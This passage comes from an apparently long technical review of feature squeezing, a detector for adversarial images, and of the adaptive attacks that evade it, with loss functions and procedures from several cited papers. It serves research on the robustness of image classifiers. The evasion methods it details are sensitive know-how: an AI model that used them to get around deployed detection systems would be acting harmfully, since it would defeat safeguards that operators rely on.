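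They suggested switching to a different set of quality factors if an adversary learned of the scheme, but did not test whether a perturbation made for one set would fail against another. Neither they nor Dziugaite and colleagues before them tried an attack that took the compression into account while computing the perturbation. Shin and Song did so by making JPEG differentiable. *Keep It Real* (2025), looking back on almost a decade of compression defenses, credits them with showing that an attacker could bypass the JPEG defense entirely.

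## Feature squeezing as a detector, 2017

Das and colleagues had replaced the original image with a compressed one, but Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi of the University of Virginia kept the original and compared the classifier's output on it with the output on simplified copies. They published this method, which they called feature squeezing, in April 2017 and presented a much expanded version at NDSS, a security conference, in 2018. They reasoned that a mild simplification should hardly change a classifier's output for an ordinary photograph, so a large change probably meant that the original output depended on fine detail an attacker had added.

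### How the detector works

The system runs the classifier on the image as received and on one copy from each squeezer. Every run gives a list of class probabilities, g(x) for the original and g(s(x)) for the copy made by squeezer s. The score for that squeezer is the L1 distance between the two lists, the sum of the absolute differences over all classes k:

d(x) = Σₖ |g(x)ₖ − g(s(x))ₖ|

With several squeezers, the system takes the largest of the distances. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer for the unsqueezed image, so squeezing does not reduce accuracy on the images that the system accepts. The system also rejects some clean images.

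The probabilities in each list add up to 1, so the distance ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Half the distance is the share of probability that squeezing moved from some classes to others, which can be large even when the top label stays the same.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. They scored the clean images in one half of their data, chose the value that about 5% of the scores exceeded, and measured performance on the other half. In the April version, they had instead chosen the value that best separated clean images from a known set of adversarial ones, which an operator cannot do without knowing which attack to expect.

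The detector for color images used three squeezers: color-depth reduction to 5 bits, a 2 × 2 median filter, and non-local means. Non-local means replaces each small patch of the image with a weighted average of similar patches nearby, giving the most similar ones the largest weights. This averages out noise that differs from patch to patch but preserves edges that the patches share. The setting "13-3-2" means a 13 × 13 pixel search window, 3 × 3 patches, and a filter strength of 2.

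The next table illustrates the procedure with invented numbers for a three-class classifier and a threshold of 1.14, close to the CIFAR-10 threshold. Each cell lists the probabilities of cat, dog and frog, with the L1 distance from the unsqueezed prediction in brackets.

| Image | Unsqueezed | 5-bit color | Median | Non-local means | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 (0.04) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (0.40) | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 (0.20) | 0.40 |
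| Cat, small perturbation | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.87, 0.03 (0.16) | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 (1.50) | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 (0.90) | 1.50 |
| Cat, large perturbation | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.94, 0.02 (0.02) | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 (0.58) | 0.13, 0.84, 0.03 (0.22) | 0.58 |

The system accepts the clean image and returns "cat." It rejects the image with the small perturbation because the median filter restores the correct class, and the differences of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.03 add up to 1.50, which is above the threshold. The large perturbation survives all three squeezers, so its score stays below the threshold and the system accepts the image and returns "dog."

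### Single squeezers and their cost

Xu and colleagues first tested each squeezer as a plain defense, in which the classifier receives only the squeezed image. They used a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet, and made 100 adversarial images with each attack. The attacker was static throughout. They ran the attacks described earlier and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), a targeted L0 attack that finds the most influential pixels and pushes them to an extreme value.

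The table combines figures from the paper and from the NDSS talk in which Xu and colleagues presented it. The last column is the average over all attacks.

| Dataset | Squeezer | Clean accuracy without squeezer | Clean accuracy with squeezer | Accuracy on adversarial images with squeezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth | 99.43% | 99.33% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 94.84% | 89.29% | 77% |
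| ImageNet | 4-bit depth | 69.70% | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| ImageNet | 2 × 2 median | 69.70% | 65.40% | 68.11% |
| ImageNet | Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 69.70% | 65.40% | 57.11% |

Without a squeezer, accuracy on adversarial images averaged 13.0% on MNIST and 2.78% on ImageNet. With the median filter, it was 68.11% on ImageNet. This can be higher than the filter's accuracy on clean images because Xu and colleagues define adversarial images as starting from pictures the network classifies correctly, while clean accuracy covers all pictures.

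Reducing color depth lowers accuracy on clean images far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In the April version, rounding to 1 bit corrected 13 of the MNIST network's 10,000 test predictions and made 19 correct ones wrong, a net loss of six. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ordinary images was 92.57% accurate. This fell to 91.76% with 5 bits, 89.68% with 4, 82.27% with 3 and 34.40% with 1. Training a new network on 1-bit images raised the 1-bit accuracy to 77.00%.

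The 2 × 2 median filter more than doubled the DenseNet's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 5.16% to 10.71%. Xu and colleagues had expected median filtering to do less harm on larger images, where the window covers a smaller part of the subject. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on ImageNet, compared with 5.55 on CIFAR-10, so any benefit from larger images was small.

### Many small changes and few large ones

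The results behind these averages vary widely by attack. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding restored the correct label for 100% of the CW-L∞ images and 0% of the CW-L0 images.

CW-L∞ changes MNIST's near-black and near-white pixels too little to move them across the rounding boundary. But CW-L0 doesn't limit how much any one pixel can change. If it raises a black pixel to 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, rounding makes the pixel fully white and strengthens the attack.

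In the April version's FGSM test on MNIST, 1-bit rounding raised accuracy from 10.74% to 94.44% at ε = 0.3, or about 77 gray levels. Accuracy with rounding was still 89.54% at ε = 0.4 but dropped to 57.59% at ε = 0.5, where a black pixel can reach the rounding threshold.

A median filter has the opposite strength, because it removes isolated altered pixels however large the change. With a 3 × 3 filter, accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images attacked with JSMA rose from 1.40% to 97.60%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the two squeezers complement each other, and their detection rates on MNIST bear this out:

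| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW, L∞ | CW, L2 | CW, L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit depth | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 2 × 2 median | 73.1% | 27.7% | 100% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Both together | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Together the two squeezers caught more CW-L0 images than either did alone, so each must have caught some that the other missed. The depth squeezer detected 55.6% of these images, even though it had never restored the correct label when used as a plain defense. This was possible because detection only requires the probabilities to shift by more than the threshold, which was just 0.0005 for 1-bit rounding on MNIST.

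The squeezers' strengths are less distinct on color photographs, where the median filter also did well against attacks that spread small changes over the image. In a short note from May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi tested the 2 × 2 median alone on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The filter cut the success rate of targeted CW attacks from nearly 100% to below 6% in all three norms on both datasets. They attributed this partly to the attacks' aim of changing the image as little as possible, which leaves a perturbation that is easy to disturb.

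After filtering, the network assigned only 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 images from the targeted L2 attack to the attacker's class, but it classified just 67.2% correctly and put the remaining 29.5% in other wrong classes. Most of these remaining errors probably come from the filter and the network rather than the attack, since the same network labeled only 73.0% of clean images correctly after filtering.

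### A gray image that becomes any picture

One reason not to classify squeezed images directly is that accuracy on clean images drops. Xu and colleagues also warned that a squeezer used by itself can give an attacker new opportunities. For example, a grayscale image could contain only pixels of 0.49 and 0.51 on the unit scale. These values are about five gray levels apart, so a person sees a uniform gray square. Rounding to one bit turns 0.49 black and 0.51 white, so an attacker who chooses which pixels get which value can make the squeezed image any black-and-white picture, including a clear 7.

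A system that classified only the rounded image would confidently return "7" for a square that looks empty. The detector also classifies the gray original, and that prediction is unlikely to match the one for the crisp digit in the rounded image. The distance between the two predictions should then exceed the threshold, causing the detector to reject the image.

To evade the detector, an attacker must make the classifier mislabel the unsqueezed image while keeping its predictions on the squeezed versions close to that wrong answer. Xu and colleagues considered this much harder than fooling the classifier alone. Warren He and colleagues challenged that view within months, and Xu's group then tested it themselves. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) still use feature squeezing as a baseline, but count it among the heuristic detectors that adaptive attackers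 routinely bypass.

### Joint detection

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected the most adversarial images across all attacks. The detection rates below include only successful attacks. The fourth column lists half the threshold.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Share of probability that must move | Detection rate | False positives |
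|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 0.15% | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 57% | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 61% | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing disturbs clean images more in some datasets than in others. On MNIST it hardly affects them, so a shift of 0.15% of the probability is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, at least one squeezer moved more than 57% of the probability for one clean image in twenty. A threshold that allows for shifts this large can also miss adversarial images whose predictions shift no more than that.

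Although the thresholds came from clean images only, the choice of squeezers depended on the attacks in the test. The published detection rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the same systems would achieve against unfamiliar attacks. The false positive rate on ImageNet was also well above the intended 5%.

At a false positive rate of 8.33%, the ImageNet detector rejects one clean photograph in twelve. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, then out of 100,000 images it would reject about 86 adversarial ones and about 8,300 clean ones, so only about 1% of its rejections would be right. An operator could raise the threshold to reject fewer clean images, but would then miss more attacks. Xu and colleagues raised the threshold for a comparison with MagNet, a detector based on networks trained to reconstruct clean images. At a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing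 detected 78.75% of successful attacks, compared with MagNet's 95.61%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, it detected 61.88%, compared with MagNet's 50.46%.

False positives also depend on the classifier. In the May 2017 note, the detector caught 95.27% of the CW images but wrongly rejected 20.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Xu and colleagues blamed these errors on the weak classifier, which was 78.3% accurate and gave unstable predictions for many clean images.

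A threshold set on one kind of clean image may not suit another. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applies the same principle to programs that detect faked pictures, scoring each image by how much a 3 × 3 median filter changes the program's output. For one such program, this score separated attacked fakes from untouched fakes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance. When the comparison included genuine photographs compressed as JPEGs at quality 80, the AUROC for a pair of programs was 0.530, because ordinary compression had made harmless pictures look like attacked ones.

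### The weak spot: FGSM and BIM

The average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 84.53%, but the rate for FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, was only about 21%. The best single squeezer detected 18.75% of FGSM images. With 100 images per attack, half of them used for validation, these rates correspond to ten and nine images out of 48. The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but most FGSM images clearly went undetected. BIM was the next hardest attack to detect, at 55% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best single squeezers detected 35.85% of FGSM images and 55.56% of BIM images.

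Xu and colleagues found this surprising. They suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger perturbations than the newer attacks, and that squeezers are suited to removing small ones. Their measurements support this explanation for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM made smaller perturbations than CW-L∞, yet the detector missed more of the BIM images.

A later retest suggests that the strength of the misclassification also matters. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) tested eight detectors against static attackers in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Their version of feature squeezing used nearly the same squeezers as the original and had a false positive rate of about 5%. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with L∞ budgets in gray levels and L2 budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

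| Attack | Budget | Accuracy of the undefended network | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 0.25 | 13.97% | 73.59% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.3125 | 8.19% | 67.14% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.5 | 5.52% | 45.36% |
| FGSM | 8 | 14.45% | 29.33% |
| BIM | 8 | 1.9% | 8.74% |
| PGD, L∞ | 16 | 0.28% | 0.20% |

The weakest L2 attack and FGSM left the network with almost the same accuracy, but the detector caught 73.59% of the L2 images and only 29.33% of the FGSM images. An FGSM perturbation of 8 gray levels has an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about seven times the L2 budget of 0.25, which fits the explanation that larger perturbations are harder to detect.

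With a budget of 8 gray levels, the detector caught less than a third as many BIM images as FGSM images. Perturbation size cannot explain the difference, because FGSM already uses the full budget at nearly every pixel and BIM's perturbation can hardly be larger. But BIM keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which can push the image so far into the wrong class that the squeezed copies stay there too, as with the large perturbation in the invented example. With PGD at a budget of 16 gray levels, the detector rejected 0.20% of the adversarial images and 5.07% of the clean ones, so the network's predictions were more stable under squeezing for the attacked images than for ordinary photographs.

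Aldahdooh and colleagues measured detection rates, averaged over all the white-box attacks, of 94.61% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers) and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). The MNIST rate is close to the original result, but the CIFAR-10 rate is about half the original. The difference comes largely from the choice of attacks, since the retest included many iterated attacks with budgets of 8 and 16 gray levels.

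In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 2 gray levels. It detected 100% of PGD images, 5% of FGSM images and 14% of CW images. The high PGD rate and low CW rate reverse the earlier pattern, and the comparison doesn't list a false positive rate, which might help explain the reversal. Only the poor FGSM result recurs in all three CIFAR-10 evaluations.

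## Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing, 2017 to 2018

Xu and colleagues expected their detector to be hard to evade. In June 2017, two months after feature squeezing first appeared, He, Wei and colleagues at UC Berkeley tested this in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. Feature squeezing was one of their three test cases because Xu's group had chosen its two squeezers to complement each other.

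Their attacker knew the network's weights and every detail of the defense. For each dataset, they drew 100 test images at random, dropped those the classifier already misclassified, and searched for small untargeted perturbations with the L2 form of the CW attack. They set no limit on perturbation size and reported the mean L2 length of the successful perturbations, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Against undefended classifiers, this mean was 1.38 on MNIST and 0.214 on CIFAR-10. An effective defense should make the search fail or require much larger perturbations.

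### Getting past color-depth reduction

Because rounding leaves an optimizer no gradient to follow, He and colleagues ran theirs on the classifier without the rounding step and used the rounded image only as a check:

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation.
2. Take one optimization step, using the gradients of the unsqueezed network.
3. Round a copy of the resulting image to the reduced color depth and classify the copy. If the label is wrong, save the unrounded image.
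4. Go back to step 2 until the run ends, then restart from a different random perturbation.
5. Of all the saved images, keep the one closest to the original.

Step 2 does not steer the optimizer toward images that still fool the classifier after rounding, so the method depends partly on luck. He and colleagues acknowledged that it might not work in general, but it worked on every MNIST image at 1 bit, with a mean L2 perturbation length of 3.86, and on every CIFAR-10 image at 3 bits, with a mean of 0.945.

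On MNIST, 1-bit rounding nearly tripled the perturbation the attacker needed, to a mean length of 3.86. Flipping a black pixel takes a change of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared length, so a perturbation of that length can flip about 60 of the 784 pixels. With 2 bits, a black pixel changes once it has risen by a sixth of the scale. The mean length dropped to 1.69, and the attack had a success rate of 99%. With 3 to 7 bits, the mean length was between 1.33 and 1.44, about the same as with no defense.

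On CIFAR-10 the increase was larger, from 0.214 to 0.945, but the perturbations were still small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a perturbation of length 0.945 changes each value by about four gray levels, and He and colleagues described the result as imperceptible. Some images needed much smaller perturbations. The shortest among their published examples has a length of 0.0194, equivalent to changing a single color value by five gray levels. Rounding alone had probably brought that image close to being misclassified.

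In an appendix, He and colleagues described an alternative attack that does use gradients. It gives each pixel value a probability distribution over the allowed levels, draws a complete rounded image from these distributions, and adjusts the probabilities to make the classifier fail. The Gumbel-Softmax technique makes this possible by passing gradients back through the random draw. The attack also succeeded on every image, but its perturbations were longer, at 7.49 on MNIST at 1 bit and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. Much of that length comes from rounding, because the method always produces an already rounded image. Rounding the clean images alone moves them by 2.57 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10.

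### Differentiating through the median filter

Gradients pass through a median filter, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. Warren He and colleagues did this with their own version of the filter, because TensorFlow didn't include one. The attack succeeded on every image. The mean perturbation length was 1.29 on MNIST with a 3 × 3 window and 0.205 on CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 window, both slightly below the undefended baseline. By this measure the filter gave no protection, although the same 3 × 3 window had worked almost perfectly on MNIST in Xu's static test with JSMA.

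Larger windows did not help. With a 5 × 5 window on MNIST, the attacker needed a perturbation with a mean length of only 0.612, less than half the baseline. He et al. noted that some filters make adversarial images easier to find but did not explain why. The likely reason is that handwritten strokes are thin. A straight stroke two pixels wide fills at most 10 of the 25 pixels in the window, so the filter erases it, and a digit missing part of its strokes needs little further change to be misread. The 2 × 2 window did best on MNIST, at 1.57, only 14% above the baseline.

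### Evading the detector

In their conference slides, He and colleagues list three aims for the loss in their attack on the combined detector: a wrong prediction, a small L1 distance between the predictions, and a small perturbation. They ran two copies of the network, one on the plain image and one on the median-filtered image, and weighted their gradients equally. They took no gradients from the color-depth branch and used it only to compute the detector's score for each candidate. They kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu's group on MNIST in the April 2017 version.

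The attack again succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean L2 lengths for the main configurations, all with a success rate of 100%.

| Dataset | Defense | Undefended | Defended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth | 1.38 | 3.86 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | Detector: 1-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit depth | 0.214 | 0.945 | 4.4 |
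| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Detector: 3-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 |

Fooling the detector required perturbations 23% longer than fooling color-depth reduction alone on MNIST, but 36% shorter on CIFAR-10, where adding a second squeezer and a comparison had made the attack easier. According to the slides, an attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest component completely. When color-depth reduction is the whole defense, the classifier must mislabel the rounded image, but in the detector its prediction for the rounded image only has to be near its prediction for the original.

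Suppose the classifier gives a perturbed picture of a cat a probability of 0.52 for "dog" and 0.46 for "cat," and rounding changes these to 0.44 and 0.54. Rounding works as a plain defense here, because the top label is "cat" again. But the L1 distance between the two predictions is only 0.16, so the detector accepts the image and returns "dog."

The CIFAR-10 attack images had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unperturbed originals. Xu's group had not published a CIFAR-10 threshold for this configuration, but a detector that rejects high scores can hardly work when attacked images score lower than clean ones on average.

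### Xu's group repeats the attack

Xu and colleagues got the attack code from He's group and reran the attack for the NDSS version of their paper. They used their own seven-layer MNIST network and a new threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier 0.3076. At the new threshold, a near tie like the one in the invented example would no longer pass.

The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the images, down from 100%. Xu and colleagues also tried two targeted versions, which succeeded on 44% of the images when the target was the next digit and on 24% when it was the class the network considered least likely. They attributed the lower rates to the different network and the stricter threshold. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, which they noted was roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary CW attack, but this delay would hinder an attacker only slightly.

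*Feature Squeezing* tested adaptive attacks only on MNIST, because its detectors for color images used a non-local means filter and the researchers had no TensorFlow version of it. The paper therefore left He's CIFAR-10 result unanswered. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), a paper on a rival statistical detector, points out this gap.

Even 68% is a high success rate for an attack on a detector that had caught nearly all static adversarial images. Xu and colleagues objected that this rate was not a useful measure of robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. Such an attacker can always force a misclassification, though a person may find the resulting image suspicious or unrecognizable. They limited the change to each pixel, trying limits from 0 to 1. At 0.3, a common L∞ budget for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the images and the targeted attacks on none.

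### L2 length against the largest change

He's group measured perturbations by their L2 length and Xu's group by the largest change to any pixel (L∞), so He's success rate of 100% does not contradict Xu's 1%. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 on an MNIST image, far more than the 4.76 that He and colleagues needed. In Xu's static tests, the BIM images had a mean L2 length of 4.758, with no pixel changed by more than about 0.3. The successful adaptive images in the rerun were closer to the originals by L2 length, with a mean of 2.80 for the untargeted attack, but much further away by L∞, with a mean of 0.79.

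He's claim that an adaptive attacker can evade the detector with a small L2 perturbation therefore holds, but such a perturbation can still be easy to see. To survive 1-bit rounding on MNIST, a small L2 perturbation must make large changes to a limited number of pixels, which leaves dark or light marks on a plain background.

Xu's claim also holds, but it depends heavily on MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are so close to black or white that a change of up to 0.3 can't affect their value after 1-bit rounding. If an image had only such pixels, its rounded copy would be the same before and after the attack. The classifier would give its normal answer for the copy, which would disagree with any wrong answer for the unsqueezed image, and the detector would reject the image. The attacker can alter the rounded copy only through the gray pixels along the edges of the strokes. Any attack would struggle under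 these conditions, so the 1% is due more to this combination of squeezer, dataset and budget than to the general difficulty of evading feature squeezing.

Color photographs lack this margin. The detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet round color values to 5 bits, which leaves the rounded values 8.2 gray levels apart. A change of 8 gray levels, which hardly anyone would notice, is therefore enough to make nearly every value round to a different one.

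The test that limited the size of the perturbations may also have understated the attacker's chances on MNIST. Xu and colleagues write that they "clipped the perturbations," which suggests that they computed them without a limit and then cut them down. An attacker with an L∞ budget would search within it from the start and spread the changes more widely than an attack that minimizes the L2 norm.

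### A randomized cutoff

As a countermeasure, Xu and colleagues proposed making the squeezers unpredictable. They drew the cutoff for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, so the attacker could not know in advance which pixels would turn white. They then tested an attacker who expected this and designed each image to work at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives the attacks' success rates with no limit on the change to a pixel. The rates for the random cutoff are means over ten runs.

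| Defense | Cutoffs the attacker considered | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 0.5 | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff | 0.5 | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff | 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Randomizing the cutoff helped a great deal against the attacker who ignored the randomness. An optimizer that keeps perturbations small tends to leave pixels just past the cutoff. A black pixel raised to 0.51 turns white at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, but it stays black when a random cutoff is higher than 0.51, which happens in about 44% of draws.

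The attack on three cutoffs regained most of the success rate lost to the random cutoff. Against the least likely class, it did slightly better than the simpler attack did against the fixed cutoff, though with 100 images that difference could be chance. Cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.6 account for 89% of all draws, so an image that works across that range will usually work against the random defense. However, the perturbations were larger. Their mean L2 length in successful untargeted images rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues described many of the images as unrecognizable or suspicious-looking. Three cutoffs are a small sample of what the defender might draw, and the researchers did not report whether a larger sample would have raised the success rate further.

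*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) extends the idea to color images and to the other squeezers. On CIFAR-10, randomized 5-bit rounding raised accuracy on adversarial images to 49.19%, almost two and a half times that of ordinary 5-bit rounding. Accuracy on clean images was 85.03%, whereas Xu and colleagues had measured 94.55% without the randomness. Squeezers that already worked well gained little or nothing. On adversarial images, accuracy was 78.36% with the randomized 2 × 2 median and 77.27% with the fixed one on CIFAR-10, and 60.98% with randomized 1-bit rounding and 62.70% with fixed rounding on MNIST. These rates follow Xu's static results so closely, attack by attack, that they probably come from static attacks too. If so, they don't show how the randomized squeezers would do against an attacker who averages over the randomness.

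### Stronger attacks that ignore the squeezers

An attacker could evade the detector without knowing how it worked. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors using the networks and thresholds from the NDSS paper. They used static attacks, whose losses included neither a squeezer nor the detector's score, and tuned only the attacks' strength against the detector.

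For the CW attack, they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. Xu's group had used a κ of 10, and Sharma and Chen went up to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. They did the same with EAD, a version of the CW attack that minimizes

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖²

Here c and β are weights, f is the CW term that favors confident misclassification, and ‖x′ − x‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of all the absolute changes. The squared L2 term penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, whereas the L1 term penalizes them equally. EAD therefore tends to make fewer, larger changes than the ordinary CW attack, which is the case β = 0. For iterated FGSM, Sharma and Chen raised the L∞ limit ε and took ten steps of ε/10.

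The table shows some of their untargeted results on 100 random images per dataset. An attack counts as successful only if it also gets past the detector. For iterated FGSM, they reported the smallest budget at which its success rate peaked.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 length | Mean largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW, κ = 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | CW, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
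| MNIST | EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Iterated FGSM | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated FGSM | 100% | 1.83 | 0.07 |

The CW attack never evaded the MNIST detector at a confidence setting of κ = 10. It usually did at κ = 40, because an image misclassified by a wide margin keeps its wrong label after squeezing. EAD evaded the MNIST detector at lower confidence settings than CW. It makes large changes to individual pixels, which survive 1-bit rounding. At κ = 30, these changes had a total L1 norm of 20.17, equivalent to turning about 20 black pixels white.

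Sharma and Chen judged that the EAD images had minimal visual distortion on both datasets. Xu's group would have rejected the MNIST images, because their largest pixel changes were three times the group's limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen acknowledged that iterated FGSM, the only one of these attacks with an L∞ limit, visibly damaged the digits at the strength it needed to succeed. Their MNIST results are therefore compatible with Xu's argument for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM evaded the detector on every image while changing no pixel value by more than 0.07, or about 18 gray levels. Targeted attacks needed much larger changes, and iterated FGSM reached 100% success only at about 0.30.

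### Adaptive attacks on color images

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, carried out the test that Xu's group had left out, an adaptive attack on color images with all three squeezers in place. They minimized

cross-entropy(h(x′), t) + Σᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(Fᵢ(x′))‖₁

where h gives the classifier's probabilities, t is the target label, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the median filter, color-depth reduction and non-local means. The cross-entropy term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target, and the sum falls as the squeezed predictions approach the unsqueezed one. For color-depth reduction and non-local means, they used substitute gradients by a method called BPDA, published in 2018, so the attack no longer depended on lucky restarts. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or 25.5 gray levels.

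The attack was tested on 1,000 images from each dataset, once with cross-entropy loss and once with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, against a detector set to reject 10% of clean images. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-101, the detector caught 0.2% of the images from the cross-entropy attack and none from the CW attack. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19, it caught 0.8% and 2.1%. When the detector was set to reject 20% of clean images, it caught 7.4% and 9.6% on CIFAR-10, and 0.3% and none on ImageNet. In every test, the detector rejected clean images more often than attacked ones, so if the two were equally common, a rejected image was more likely to be clean than an accepted one.

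Yu and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but their attack on feature squeezing was so successful that a stronger one could have gained almost nothing. The more serious reservation is the perturbation budget, which they acknowledge often produces noticeable distortion. They did not report an adaptive attack on feature squeezing with a smaller budget.

An adaptive attacker can always fall back on a static attack, so static detection rates also limit how well feature squeezing can do against adaptive attacks. With a budget of 0.03, just under 8 gray levels, and a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 75.8% of static PGD images on ImageNet but only 33.6% of static CW images. It did worse on smaller color images. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* tested static attacks with a budget of 8 gray levels and reported that feature squeezing detected only 10.35% of PGD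 images on SVHN, close to its low rate for BIM on CIFAR-10. At this budget, the detector would therefore miss about nine in ten attacked images on both datasets even if adapting gave the attacker no advantage.

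## Attacking through a differentiable copy of JPEG, from 2017

Warren He and colleagues had defeated color-depth reduction and median filtering by June 2017, which left JPEG. Dawn Song, one of He's coauthors, attacked JPEG later that year with Richard Shin in a short workshop paper. He's group had relied partly on luck to get past rounding, but Shin and Song built an approximation of JPEG that lets gradients through and ran ordinary attacks on the compression and the network together.

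### A cubic in place of rounding

Only the quantizer's rounding had to change. Shin and Song wrote the rest of JPEG in standard TensorFlow operations, with 2 × 2 average pooling for the color channels and a 64 × 64 matrix for the cosine transform. They replaced the rounding function ⌊x⌉ with

⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

Suppose a DCT coefficient is 20 and its quantization step is 16. Dividing gives 1.25, which real JPEG rounds to 1 and decodes as 16. The approximation adds 0.25³, or about 0.016, to the rounded value, which then decodes as 16.25, almost the same as the real output. But the approximation has a slope of 3 × 0.25², or about 0.19, while true rounding has a slope of zero. The division and multiplication by 16 cancel, so raising the coefficient by a small amount raises the decoded coefficient by about 0.19 of that amount.

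In general the slope is 3r², where r is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. It is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 at the half-integers, where rounding switches from one value to the next. The gradient therefore gives the most weight to coefficients that need only a slight change to alter real JPEG's output, and none to those at whole numbers, which would have to move half a step. This favors changes that are likely to survive compression and gives little weight to the fine detail of smooth areas, where JPEG would erase a small perturbation.

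The cubic is still only a rough guide to true rounding. It jumps from 1.125 to 1.875 at x = 1.5, three quarters of the jump in true rounding, and the gradient doesn't reflect that jump. The slope is also the same on both sides of the boundary. A coefficient at 1.51 already rounds to 2, and raising it changes nothing in real JPEG until it reaches 2.5, but the cubic's slope there is 0.72.

### Results on ImageNet

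Shin and Song attacked a pretrained ResNet-50 on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. They computed the perturbations using the differentiable approximation of JPEG but measured accuracy with TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder and decoder. A perturbation that worked only by exploiting a quirk of the approximation's cubic function would not have lowered the measured accuracy.

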